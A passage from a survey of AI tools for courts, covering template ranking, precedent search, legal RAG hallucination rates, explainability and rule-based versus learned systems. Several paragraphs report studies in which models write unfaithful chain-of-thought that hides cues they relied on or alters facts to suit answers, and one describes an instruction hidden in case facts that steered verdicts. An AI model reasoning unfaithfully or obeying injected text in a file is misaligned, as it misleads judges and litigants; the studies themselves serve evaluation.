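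Somebody first has to decide which documents are relevant. The easiest way is to use past choices, counting the template the clerk used as right and all others as wrong. But the clerk may have chosen badly, or the law may have changed since. If two templates would have served equally well, a tool is marked wrong for suggesting the one the clerk didn't use. Many tests of precedent search, including the yearly legal search competition COLIEE, use citations in the same way. Mentzingen and colleagues object that this counts a relevant precedent as a wrong answer if nobody cited it.

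### SIGMA, a tool that learns from each chamber's habits

SIGMA also learns from past choices. This Brazilian tool recommends templates for drafting judgments and other decisions at the Federal Regional Court of the 3rd Region (TRF3) in São Paulo. TRF3's *Parecer do Grupo de Validação Ético-Jurídica (GVEJ)*, a review from December 2021, is the fullest public account and dates SIGMA's use in the court's electronic case system from 3 July 2021. The review is internal, and the 2020 project plan lists one of the review group's six members as the project's coordinator.

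A chamber first stores its own templates in SIGMA. According to TRF3's *Manual de Utilização do SIGMA*, the user then picks the type of decision and, for some drafts, the appeal or petition it will answer. A second program, SINARA, finds the references to statutes and precedents in that document. SIGMA combines these references with simpler facts, such as the type of appeal and who brought it, and checks which templates the chamber chose in earlier cases with the same features. In an invented example from the review, one template comes first because the chamber had used it in 31 cases where the federal government appealed and in 12 that cited the same article of the tax code.

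The user gets all of the chamber's templates, with the most likely at the top. She can search them by keyword, join several and rewrite the text. If she skips choosing an appeal or petition, the same templates appear without the AI ranking.

According to the project plan, TRF3's *SIGMA* (2020), SIGMA shows a new chamber its templates in random order and improves the ranking as staff make selections. Each chamber's data stay separate so that one chamber's choices do not influence another's drafts. The reviewers recommended also separating the data of judges who share a chamber. Separating data protects judicial independence, but it makes it harder to avoid contradictory decisions, which was one of the tool's stated purposes. Two chambers that disagree on a point of tax law will each get a list that fits their own past practice.

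These documents give no accuracy figure for SIGMA. The plan was to compare the top-ranked templates with the ones users picked. Almost two years later, the reviewers wrote that nobody had created specific metrics for SIGMA and that the only available test would be how often users follow its suggestions. IRCAI's *SIGMA*, an entry in an international register, repeats the aims of speed and consistency but gives no numbers.

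Counting how often users follow the suggestions would be a poor test on its own. Clerks might pick the first template because it is the best or just because it is listed first, and whatever they pick becomes training data for the next ranking. The court could find out which by shuffling the order for a sample of files and checking whether clerks still choose the same templates. The reviewers consider it very unlikely that SIGMA influences judges' decisions, since a judge would notice that a template does not fit, but they offer no data on this either.

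The published results are F-scores for SINARA, the program that finds the references. An F-score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. SINARA scored 99% on articles of law and 79% on precedents. It scored zero on the numbered "topics" under which Brazil's Superior Court of Justice settles recurring questions, though the test probably contained only a few of these. Still, a shared topic is a strong sign that two appeals need the same template, and it is one of the reasons listed in the review's invented example.

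### Precedent search, judged by experts

Mentzingen and colleagues used experts' judgments in place of past choices. They worked with Brazil's Superintendency of Private Insurance, which prosecutes insurers and brokers for breaking its rules and decides those cases itself as an administrative court. Decisions took 1,113 days on average. The researchers collected 1,109 alleged infractions and used only the document that opened each case, so that a search could run before the case was decided.

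The researchers drew 50 cases at random and paired each with every other, giving 1,225 pairs. Three of the agency's legal experts, working separately, scored each pair from 0 to 5 for how useful one case would be as a precedent for the other. They disagreed a good deal. One expert gave the top score to 2 pairs, another to 41 and the third to 15. The number of pairs an expert found at all relevant ranged from 51 to 131. With this much disagreement, there is no single right list for a tool to reproduce, so the researchers compared each model with every expert separately as well as with their average.

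By the averaged scores, 1,058 of the pairs were irrelevant. A program that called every pair irrelevant would be right 86% of the time but find no relevant ones, so the researchers relied on recall. They tested 106 combinations of text preparation and search method. Some methods counted words and gave more weight to rare ones. Others used embeddings, including Word2Vec, an older technique that learns an embedding for each word from its neighbours. Averaging a document's word embeddings gives an embedding for the whole document.

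Several models reached a mean average recall above 70%. This measure averages recall over lists of every length from 1 to 50. With only 49 other cases to rank, the longest lists include every case, and even a random order would score about 52%. Cases with no relevant partner counted as 100%, which raises the scores further. So 70% is better than chance, but by less than it may seem. Recall among the first five suggestions, which the researchers also measured, is closer to what an analyst would experience.

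Word2Vec did best overall, with simple word counting close behind. A neural model that others had trained on documents from Brazil's Supreme Court generally did not beat them, though it matched one of the three experts very well. The researchers think a model needs training on the agency's own vocabulary. The ranking of methods may already be dated. When Silva and colleagues grouped loan decisions, an embedding model built from a recent LLM came first, although a Word2Vec model still made the top five.

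### Retrieval followed by writing

The search methods so far return existing documents. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection and gives an LLM the question and the passages it finds, and the LLM writes an answer. The *Guia Rápido do Usuário Sistema Assis*, from the state court of Rio de Janeiro (TJRJ), describes how the court's assistant, Assis, uses GPT-4 to draft decisions and judgments for first-instance judges from the documents in the electronic case file, and to answer questions about the file.

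Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, set out each step of a research system that drafts Chinese criminal judgments from the facts of a case:

1. The system compares the embedding of the facts with the embedding of every article of law and keeps the best matches.
2. A slower model reads the facts together with each of these articles and reorders them.
3. A separate search finds the single most similar earlier case. Written rules extract its charge, articles, prison term and fine.
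4. An LLM predicts the same four items for the new case.
5. Another LLM writes the judgment from the facts, the prediction and the earlier judgment.

In the fourth step the system proposes a conviction and a sentence, which goes well beyond suggesting a template. In the main test with one of the two LLMs tested, 79% of the articles cited in the drafts were correct, and the drafts included 80% of the articles they should have cited. On a second set of cases these figures fell to 73% and 67%. Retrieval alone barely improved the citations. The same LLM, trained on judgments but without retrieval, had a combined score of 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for a standard retrieval method and 79.4% for the full five-step system.

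An LLM can make errors even with retrieval because it produces text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of everything before it, including the retrieved passages. Nothing forces it to copy those passages. A case name may come from a retrieved passage, from patterns in the training data or from a mixture of the two. The LLM can therefore produce a citation that looks normal even when the search has missed the right judgment. It can also change a few words when quoting a judgment the search did find, or cite that judgment for something it does not support.

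The search step also causes errors. An embedding search is likely to return both a judgment and the later one that overrules it, because they discuss the same facts and doctrine in much the same words. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes a case where Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, presented a rule from a decision named *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal intent, the same tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Software that only checks whether a cited source exists would have missed both errors.

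For this reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether a cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings, which is stricter than checking that the citation is real. In the debtor's case, an LLM might quote a genuine judgment holding that sending a notice is enough. If a higher court has since ruled that the notice must arrive, the draft is wrong even though the quotation is accurate.

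### Measured error rates

LLMs without retrieval did very badly on early tests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, but the same paper notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinations in April 2026.

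Vendors presented retrieval as a solution to hallucination. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a preprint by researchers at Stanford, quotes LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. The researchers tested that claim in 2024 and published the final version of the paper as *Hallucination-Free* (2025). LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. Both did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, according to *AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The Stanford figures do not cover the newer products both companies have since released, which LLRX dates to January 2025 (Protégé) and August 2025 (CoCounsel).

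*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) is a more recent test of eight research systems, none of them commercial, on two collections of legal texts, one on the EU's data protection regulation. The weakest systems, built on the small model Llama3-8B, hallucinated in nearly half of their answers. The most reliable system combined GPT-5 with BM25, a search method that matches words and uses no embeddings. BM25 had done poorly in the Brazilian insurance study, where the query was the whole text of an infraction. It may work better with short questions, or the system's reliability may be mostly due to GPT-5.

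Most of the hallucinations in the 2026 study were single unsupported claims in answers that were otherwise sound. This would help explain why longer answers fail more often, which LawNext gives as one reason for Westlaw's higher rate. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported. An answer with ten claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and one with twenty has a 33% chance. A judge who checks three citations in a long draft could easily miss the one that is wrong.

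## Can a learned model explain its recommendation to a judge?

A judge who can't check every claim in a draft may use the tool's explanation to decide which ones to check. Learned models can explain a recommendation with weighted words, paths through decision trees, influential earlier cases or reasons in prose. Each gives the judge something to check, though usually less than it appears to.

A plausible explanation may convince a judge without being faithful to what produced the output. Suppose a search tool ranks the "grant the ban" template first because the creditor's standard form resembles hundreds of old requests that courts granted. A faithful explanation would mention the form, which would worry the judge. It would be plausible to cite the size of the debt and the date of the notice instead, and both facts are correct in File A, but the tool did not use them to rank the templates.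 Researchers test plausibility by asking lawyers what they think of an explanation. They test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Weighted and highlighted words

For the simplest classifiers, a list of what each word added to the score explains that score completely. If "overdue" occurs four times and has a weight of 0.5 for payment orders, it adds 2 points to the score for that template. The list accurately shows how the score was calculated, but it may not contain anything a lawyer would call a reason.

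In 2016 Aletras and colleagues published a program that predicted from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and it was right 79% of the time. The program grouped words into topics and learned a weight for each topic. Its only explanation was a list of each topic's 20 most frequent words. One list that pointed to a violation of the right to a fair trial included "court", "applicant", "January", "February" and "September". Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist long active in AI and law, doubted that a legal expert would expect such a list or that the court would find it persuasive. In his view a legal explanation has to show why a particular rule should govern the case, which counting words cannot do. The list could still have helped a judge, because the presence of "January" was a good reason to distrust the program.

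Neural models have no single weight per word, so researchers estimate which passages mattered and highlight them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tests two such methods on cases from the same court. It measures sufficiency, which is how much confidence the model keeps when given only the highlighted text, and comprehensiveness, which is how much confidence it loses when that text is removed.

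Suppose a model puts the probability of a violation at 50% when given a blank page and 90% when given the full text, a gain of 40 points. If the highlighted passages alone raise the probability to 85%, they recover 35 of the 40 points, so sufficiency is about 88%. If deleting those passages from the full text lowers the probability to 60%, the drop is 30 of the 40 points, so comprehensiveness is 75%.

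The highlights scored well on faithfulness. Namazov and colleagues then had one legal expert mark the passages that supported the violation in ten cases, and a second expert assess both these passages and the automatic highlights. The models' "reasons" differed substantially from the lawyers'. The study was small, with only ten cases and one assessor, but the result is plausible because a passage can lead a model to a prediction without supporting that prediction in law.

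Mislabelled training data may be part of the problem. Namazov and colleagues found that in one widely used collection, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. Most of the others were applications the court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. A faithful explanation of a model trained on those labels would partly describe the features of inadmissible applications.

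### Paths through decision trees

A learned decision tree classifies a text by applying a series of tests, such as whether a word occurs more than twice. The path through these tests is a full account of how a single tree reached its output. It resembles an expert system's inference trace, but its conditions concern word counts instead of law.

*Automatic explanation of the classification of Spanish legal judgments* (González-González, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) uses the paths through decision trees to explain how a program sorts judgments into areas of law, such as contract or family law. The collection held 96,163 judgments. On criminal cases, a single tree found the main category only 57% of the time, while a forest of trees that vote on the answer reached 78%. But the forests contained between 200 and 2,000 trees, too many for anyone to read the path through each one.

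The program therefore condenses them, keeping only the conditions that require a term to occur more often than some threshold. Many of these terms are fragments such as "hipotec", which the program expands to "hipotecario" (mortgage-related). A lawyer picked the terms she thought relevant from the 50 most frequent in each area of law. The user gets a sentence that lists the selected terms first and any others after them.

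Each step makes the explanation easier to read and less complete. The lawyer rejected "l segur" as meaningless, although the fragment probably came from "seguridad social" and helped the program recognise social security cases. She accepted over 90% of the terms in most areas, which is good evidence that they are plausible but little evidence that they reflect how the program reached its recommendation. The explanation could still help a clerk notice that the program has put a mortgage dispute under family law.

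This kind of explanation would fail in File B, where the court must refuse the ban because the notice is missing. A tree might capture the missing notice with a condition such as "the word 'notice' occurs no more than once", but the program drops conditions of that type. Highlighting has the same weakness, since it cannot mark text that isn't there.

A counterfactual explanation can deal with missing facts. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe it as the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. For a driver fined for running a red light, that change would be stopping. For File B, the court could fill in a notice date, run the embedding search again and compare the results. "Grant the ban" came first both with and without the notice, so the judge would learn that the tool does not take notice into account.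 She can check this without access to the model's weights, but someone has to think of changing the notice.

### High scores with two conditions missing

A high accuracy score might seem to make such checks unnecessary. Bench-Capon had already shown in 1993 that it does not. He invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, with six conditions:

- The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
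- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is married to the patient.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained neural networks on 2,400 artificial cases, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant details to each. The networks scored about 99% on new cases of the same kind, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

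The networks did not need these conditions because the ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average. An applicant who was too young usually also had too much money or too few contributions, so a network could reject her without considering her age. Checking only four of the six conditions classified 98.95% of the cases correctly.

If 3% of the cases in any test depend on a condition, a model that ignores the condition loses at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. For example, if 30 of 1,000 requests for travel bans fail only because the debtor had no proper notice, a model that correctly applies every rule except the one on notice is 97% accurate, but it recommends a ban for all 30 of those debtors.

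Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and got almost the same result. The networks again scored about 99% on ordinary test cases, but only 71% to 73% on cases where each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. On test sets where only age or only distance decided the outcome, they scored between 50% and 53%, roughly the same as guessing.

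More training data helped only a little. With 50,000 cases, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.8%, but scores on the two special tests reached only 60% to 67%. Changing the kind of cases in the training data worked much better. When the ineligible applicants in the larger training set each failed just one condition, the simplest network scored over 98% on age and 97% on distance.

The researchers then tested networks on real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. One of the law's requirements is that the wrongful act can be attributed to the person who committed it. But when only this requirement was missing, the largest network still predicted a duty to pay 87.5% of the time.

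These test sets are probably the most useful part of the experiments for a court. Before buying a tool, the court could prepare pairs of files that differ only in the notice, the amount or the identity of the debtor, and check whether the recommendation changes when it should. Steging and colleagues' method needs an expert who can list the conditions, which is hard where the law uses words like "reasonable". It also tests the tool in general and does not explain any particular recommendation.

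### Earlier cases that shaped the model

Lawyers usually justify a decision by citing other decisions. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, therefore looked for the training cases that most affected a model's prediction. The direct method would be to remove one training case, retrain the model and measure how its error on the new case changes. Repeating this for every training case would mean retraining the model more than 8,000 times.

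They used a shortcut called an influence function, which estimates what would happen if one old case counted slightly more in training:

```
influence(old, new) = − g(new)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(old)
```

Here g(old) lists how the model's error on the old case would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly, and g(new) does the same for the new case. H describes how these effects change as the weights move, and the small T means the multiplication gives a single number. A negative result means the old case helped the model with the new one, because counting the old case more heavily would reduce the error on the new one.

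Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with the precedents that judges of the European Court of Human Rights had used. They separated precedents that a judge applied, reaching the same outcome, from those that a judge distinguished, reaching a different outcome because the facts differed. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The highest correlation was 0.18, for applied precedents in which the court had found a violation. For distinguished precedents, the correlations were close to zero or negative.

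The 0.18 comes from a broad definition of precedent, which includes every earlier case about the same articles of the Convention. For precedents that the judges actually cited, the best correlation was only 0.013, but the measure keeps correlations low when judges cite few of the available cases. If a judge cites 5 out of 8,000 cases, even a model that ranked those five at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.04. This affects the broad definition much less, so its low figure is stronger evidence that the models use precedent differently from judges.

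The models that predicted more accurately did not match the judges more closely. The most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate had 0.137. All the models were small by present standards, so the result may not hold for current LLMs.

A judge can at least read an influential case and decide whether it applies to the debtor. However, the score does not show which part of the case influenced the model, and that part could again be the creditor's standard form. A list of similar judgments, like the one in the Kazakh search tool, shows which texts are close to the claim rather than which cases shaped the model.

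### Reasons written by an LLM

LLMs can write reasons that look like part of a judgment. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system for Indian appeals that writes an explanation with sections on the facts, the legal issues, the applicable law and the reasoning. The LLM receives the predicted outcome first and then writes a justification for it. Three practising advocates rated 100 of these explanations. Those written by GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 out of 5 for how well they connected the facts to the outcome, although about one in five of that model's predictions were wrong.

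These ratings measure plausibility. The system's task was also easier than a judge's. Nair and Anish have it extract the appeal court's own rulings from the case document before it predicts the result, and a judge who has yet to decide the appeal has no such rulings.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model produces to justify an answer it has already chosen. Asking the LLM to reason before it answers may not solve this problem, because the written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can also be unfaithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found models relying on hidden cues in a question without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues later found that newer reasoning models also seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

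The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to pairs of reversed questions. In the pairs it classed as unfaithful, models often altered the facts to suit the answer, and in a median of 45% of these pairs they switched to a different argument. A judge could try something similar by asking an assistant whether the debtor's notice was proper and then, in a new session, whether it was defective. If it confidently answered "yes" both times, she would have reason not to rely on either answer.

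In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law it names. They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the law in the question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The model is asked in one version whether this violates the right to private life, and in the other whether it violates the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the law it names should normally find a violation only in the first version.

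The seven models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. When the authority changed, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. In a test that involved choosing the correct holding of US decisions, the answer changed in at most 21.7% of cases.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. If the correct answer is "no violation" under both articles, the verdict should stay the same. In the test on US decisions, the researchers replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, so a careful lawyer might also have kept the same answer. On one set of European cases, rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts, so some of the measured changes are noise. The main comparisons used 30 cases per model and tested freely downloadable models,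 mostly much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Even so, the study makes it hard to treat the name of a statute as proof that the verdict depends on it.

Sadhu and colleagues also hid an instruction in the facts, worded as a note from the registry, telling the model to find a violation. The verdict matched the instruction in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, though some of those verdicts would have been the same without it. The parties write much of what is in a court file, so this vulnerability matters at least as much as the quality of the explanation.

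Outsiders may be unable to test a commercial model's full reasoning because the provider can withhold it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined a closed model whose provider charges users for reasoning it never shows them. It also found that LLMs asked to grade legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than with trained human annotators. The LLMs graded too generously on proportionality, the hardest step, which involves deciding whether a restriction of a right goes further than its purpose justifies.

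Some results are more encouraging. To test *JPO* (2026), a method of training models to predict criminal judgments, lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The researchers then measured how often the prediction changed as it should. In early experiments, the model that wrote the training examples produced its explanations by working backward from the known answer. When the researchers made it reason forward from the facts, the model trained on its examples responded to the edited facts much more consistently.

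The researchers take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. It is stronger evidence that the prediction depends on the right facts, because a model could respond correctly to the amount of drugs and still write a misleading account of how it did so. For a court, though, a tool that reliably responds to the decisive facts may be more useful than one that accurately explains how it reached its prediction.

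### Does a prediction help in the case at hand?

A judge might ignore the explanation and rely on the tool's record. If a program has been right in 80% of past cases, its prediction would seem to be worth knowing. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, argue that it does not tell her how to decide the case before her. Their argument runs as follows:

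1. A test score describes a group of cases. It might show that 80% of the cases in which the program predicted "grant" ended that way.
2. The judge needs to know about one case, namely how likely it is that a rational judge would grant this request.
3. Applying the group's percentage to the single case assumes that nothing else about the case is relevant. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, and we know only that a man is called Giovanni, we can put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. Once we learn that his surname is Dutch, we can't.
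4. The judge always knows more than the prediction, because she has the file.
5. The prediction therefore does not tell her what the normal decision in this case would be.

The third premise is sound, but the conclusion may be too strong if it means that the prediction is worthless. Giovanni's first name is still some evidence after we learn his surname, and a doctor who has examined a patient still uses statistics about similar patients. Bex and Prakken reply that nobody knows how a judge should combine the percentage with the details in the file. They also fear that judges will treat the prediction as the normal outcome, feel pressure to follow it and think less carefully. The program has usually worked from the same documents as the judge, so its prediction adds no new fact about the debtor.

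The best reply comes from the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, whose question the two authors report. If research showed that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow the program than when they study each case themselves, following it would seem to be the rational choice.

Bex and Prakken accept that judges could be right to follow a program if the aim is to make as few errors as possible in the long run. They compare this to a bank, which can rely on statistics about groups of borrowers because it cares about total losses. But a borrower wants the bank to consider her own circumstances, and they believe most court procedures exist to give people that kind of individual attention. They add that the reduction in errors would be hard to prove and might disappear if judges followed the program only some of the time.

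Reducing errors and doing individual justice are less opposed than they seem, because a debtor who loses his right to travel through a judge's mistake has not received individual justice, however carefully she read his file. The stronger objection is practical. Researchers need a standard of correctness that does not depend on past decisions to count errors, but the program usually learned from those decisions. If every judge followed the program, its accuracy measured against their decisions would rise to 100%, even where it was wrong in law.

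Bex and Prakken conclude that only the content of an explanation can help the judge. They compare the tool to a law journal. A court decides whether the journal is good enough to subscribe to, but a judge must still assess the argument in any article she reads. On this view, it matters less whether an LLM's reasons are faithful. How the model produced the argument that a notice must reach the debtor, for example, does not affect whether that argument is correct.

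### Passages that a judge can verify

A tool can link its statements to sources instead of describing its own workings. In a draft, the sentence "the creditor sent notice on 3 March" would link to the page of the file with the posting record, and the rule on notice would link to the statute or judgment. The judge can open both and check whether they support the text, which she already knows how to do.

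These links do not show why the tool suggested granting the ban or which other templates it ranked lower. They also cover only what the draft mentions. If the returned envelope is on page 40 and the draft leaves it out, the recommendation can be wrong even though every link is correct.

A judge who checks one file at a time cannot see a pattern across cases. A tool that favours a certain creditor's standard form might still produce a well-sourced draft in every case. The court would notice this preference only by comparing many files, or by changing the creditor's name and running the same file again.

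## What is gained and lost by choosing rules, learning or both?

A court can read written rules before it starts using a tool, but someone has to write them, and every case file has to contain facts that the rules can use. A model can be trained on old files as they are, but the court can find out how it behaves only by testing it. In a hybrid system, the court can read some steps but has to test the others.

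### Rules for 600,000 files a year

In Colombia anyone can file a tutela, an urgent action to protect a fundamental right. Every tutela decision then goes to the Constitutional Court, which picks a few for review. In 2019 it received 620,242 files and issued 404 tutela judgments. Law students summarise the files, and two justices drawn by lot each month choose the cases. PretorIA, the court's tool for sorting the files, labels the lower courts' decisions using a list that court staff drew up. Staff can then search by label.

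Derechos Digitales interviewed the court's secretary general and technical team in 2020 for *AI and Inclusion* and found that PretorIA used rules written by staff, not a learned model. The rules look for keywords and sentence patterns. For example, a label might apply if one expression occurs together with a second and without a third. The developer, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, nevertheless advertised "supervised machine learning". It also claimed that PretorIA had picked 32 priority cases out of 2,016 in under two minutes. Derechos Digitales traced that figure to an earlier trial of Prometea, a different program that prosecutors in Buenos Aires use to draft legal opinions.

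Sources still disagree about how PretorIA relates to Prometea. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), from the university that led the project, presents PretorIA as Prometea under a new name. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026) lists Prometea as a second tool at the court and credits it with cutting the selection of urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. Derechos Digitales' account is more convincing because its researchers spoke to the people who were taking over the code, but it describes the tool before the court had put it into use. By March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, PretorIA processed about 4,500 cases a day and staff still reviewed each one by hand. The school calls it a "trained search engine", which could mean that the court has since added machine learning, or could be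 loose wording.

The OECD reports that the court made explainability a top priority because PretorIA could influence which cases it hears. This doesn't show that the court rejected a neural model over explainability. Five groups sent proposals, and the published reasons for choosing the Buenos Aires team were its approach, knowledge of the court, experience, cost and schedule.

The rules took a lot of work. The court's team began discussing them with the developers in November 2019 and was still deciding which labels were ready for use in December 2020. Staff also labelled some 2,500 decisions by hand to compare with the program's labels, and they expect to repeat this with new decisions for as long as they use the technique. Rules that read free text need hand labelling, which people usually consider a drawback of learned models, because nobody can tell from a keyword pattern how many decisions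 it will miss.

### The two kinds side by side

| | Rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of cases | Only situations that someone has written rules for. The Kazakh travel ban program covers one kind of order. | Any file that resembles the old ones, even if nobody has listed what makes them similar. |
| Cost of building | Mostly experts' time. Derechos Digitales describe over a year of work on PretorIA. | Low if the court already stores clerks' choices, as with SIGMA in Brazil. High if lawyers have to label files. |
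| Upkeep | People edit the affected rules. Edits can spread: Sergot and colleagues had to change every rule that mentioned parents. | Developers usually need cases decided under the new law before they can retrain the model. |
| Typical errors | A misstated rule gives the same wrong result every time, as with the abandoned newborn under the British Nationality Act. | The model ignores a condition that rarely decides a case, as in the experiments by Steging and colleagues. |
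| Ease of audit | A lawyer can read the rules and the trace, but they do not show which other readings of the law the programmer rejected. | The weights tell a lawyer very little, so she has to test the model with files that differ in one fact. |
| Free text | A form, a clerk or a keyword pattern has to supply the facts. | The model reads the text directly, but a single missing line may barely change its output, as in File B. |
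| Unusual cases | The program gives its default result, or asks for a missing fact if its authors provided for that, as in the Toulouse framework. | A classifier still ranks one of its templates first, because its percentages always add up to 100. |

The task largely determines which rows matter most. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, suggest asking whether the legal terms are well defined and whether experts can list all the relevant factors. If both are true, they recommend rules. If the list is complete but judges have discretion in weighing the factors, they recommend learning the weights from past cases. If nobody can complete the list, they think learning will not work either. The experts they consulted put child custody in this group.

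The advice about incomplete lists is somewhat outdated, because a modern model can read a whole case file without a list of factors. But a court would still need such a list to know which conditions to test the model on.

### A statute amended on 1 January

Suppose the Kazakh legislature raises the debt threshold for travel bans from 40 to 60 indices, for requests filed from 1 January. The programmer keeps the old Rule 2 for earlier requests and adds a version with the new number. A lawyer then writes a few test files with the results that the law requires:

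| Request filed | Debt | Proper notice | Expected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 55 | yes | grant, under the old threshold |
| 2 January | 55 | yes | refuse |
| 2 January | 60 | yes | refuse, because 60 does not exceed 60 |
| 2 January | 61 | yes | grant |
| 2 January | 61 | no | refuse |

If the program gives all five results, the court can use the new rule the same day. It should also rerun its older test files in case the edit broke something else.

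Other amendments are harder to encode. If the legislature replaced "proper notice" with "effective notice", the programmer would have to guess what the new phrase meant before any court had interpreted it, and the program would apply that guess as soon as the amendment took effect. A judge could at least find the guess in the rules and dispute it.

A classifier trained on the registry's files has only examples from before the change, when clerks granted bans for debts of 55 indices. It will probably still rank "grant the ban" first for such debts. If the registry gets 1,000 requests a month and 150 fall between the two thresholds, up to 150 suggestions a month could be wrong.

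Retraining helps little at first. After three months the registry has 3,000 files under the new law and perhaps 36,000 from the three years before, so the new files make up less than 8% of the training data. The developers could drop the old files, but then the model would lose its examples of everything the amendment left unchanged. They could relabel the old files by applying the new threshold, but the program that relabelled them would already contain the rule. If busy judges sign some of the incorrect drafts in the meantime, those orders will enter the training data as examples of the new law.

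Some learned tools adapt faster. With an embedding search, the court can replace an outdated template at once, although a search for precedents will still return judgments made under the old threshold. An LLM with retrieval can retrieve the amended statute as soon as someone adds it to the collection, but the tests by Sadhu and colleagues suggest that it might still not follow the new text. The court should therefore run the same five test files through the LLM, several times each because its answers can vary.

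All this follows from how the tools work, but published measurements of court tools before and after an amendment to the law are hard to find. A court could collect them simply by recording how often judges change the suggested draft in the months on either side of the amendment.

### Facts that arrive in a letter

Rules do much worse when the facts come as free text. Suppose the debtor writes that he moved in with his daughter in February and first heard about the debt at the airport. A lawyer would see at once that he denies receiving notice, but the pattern "did not receive" wouldn't match anything in his letter. Staff can add "first heard", but the next debtor will put it differently. Broader patterns produce false matches, since "received notice" also matches "I never received notice".

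PretorIA's rules can handle some of this because they can exclude expressions as well as require them. The tool's task is also easier because it processes decisions by judges, who probably repeat standard phrases far more than debtors do.

A learned model works better on the letter. Trained on enough letters that deny notice, it can recognise wordings that nobody listed, and an LLM can often do this without examples from the registry. Neither can determine whether the debtor is telling the truth, or whether a notice sent to his old address was proper. But a court could ask the model only what the letter claims about notice. A clerk can check that answer in a few seconds, while checking a suggestion to grant the ban means going through the whole file.

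### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Many people believe that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, so a court must trade accuracy against explainability. The Spanish study of judgments supports this view. On criminal cases, a forest of decision trees too large to read beat a single readable tree by 21 percentage points. Both used the same files, so the gap is a fair measure of how much performance was lost on that task by using the readable model. But both models were learned, so the comparison is not evidence about written rules.

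Six written rules correctly decide every case about Bench-Capon's invented pension benefit, while the neural networks got some wrong. The comparison favours the rules, because the correct answers came from the same six conditions. It still illustrates why a trade-off need not arise. If the law states the conditions and the file supplies the facts, nothing is left to learn, so a learned model can at best match the rules.

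The trade-off therefore seems real when the hard part of a task is reading text, but weak or absent when it is applying clear conditions. Even with text, the trade-off can be small. In the Brazilian insurance study, simple word counts performed nearly as well as the best embedding method.

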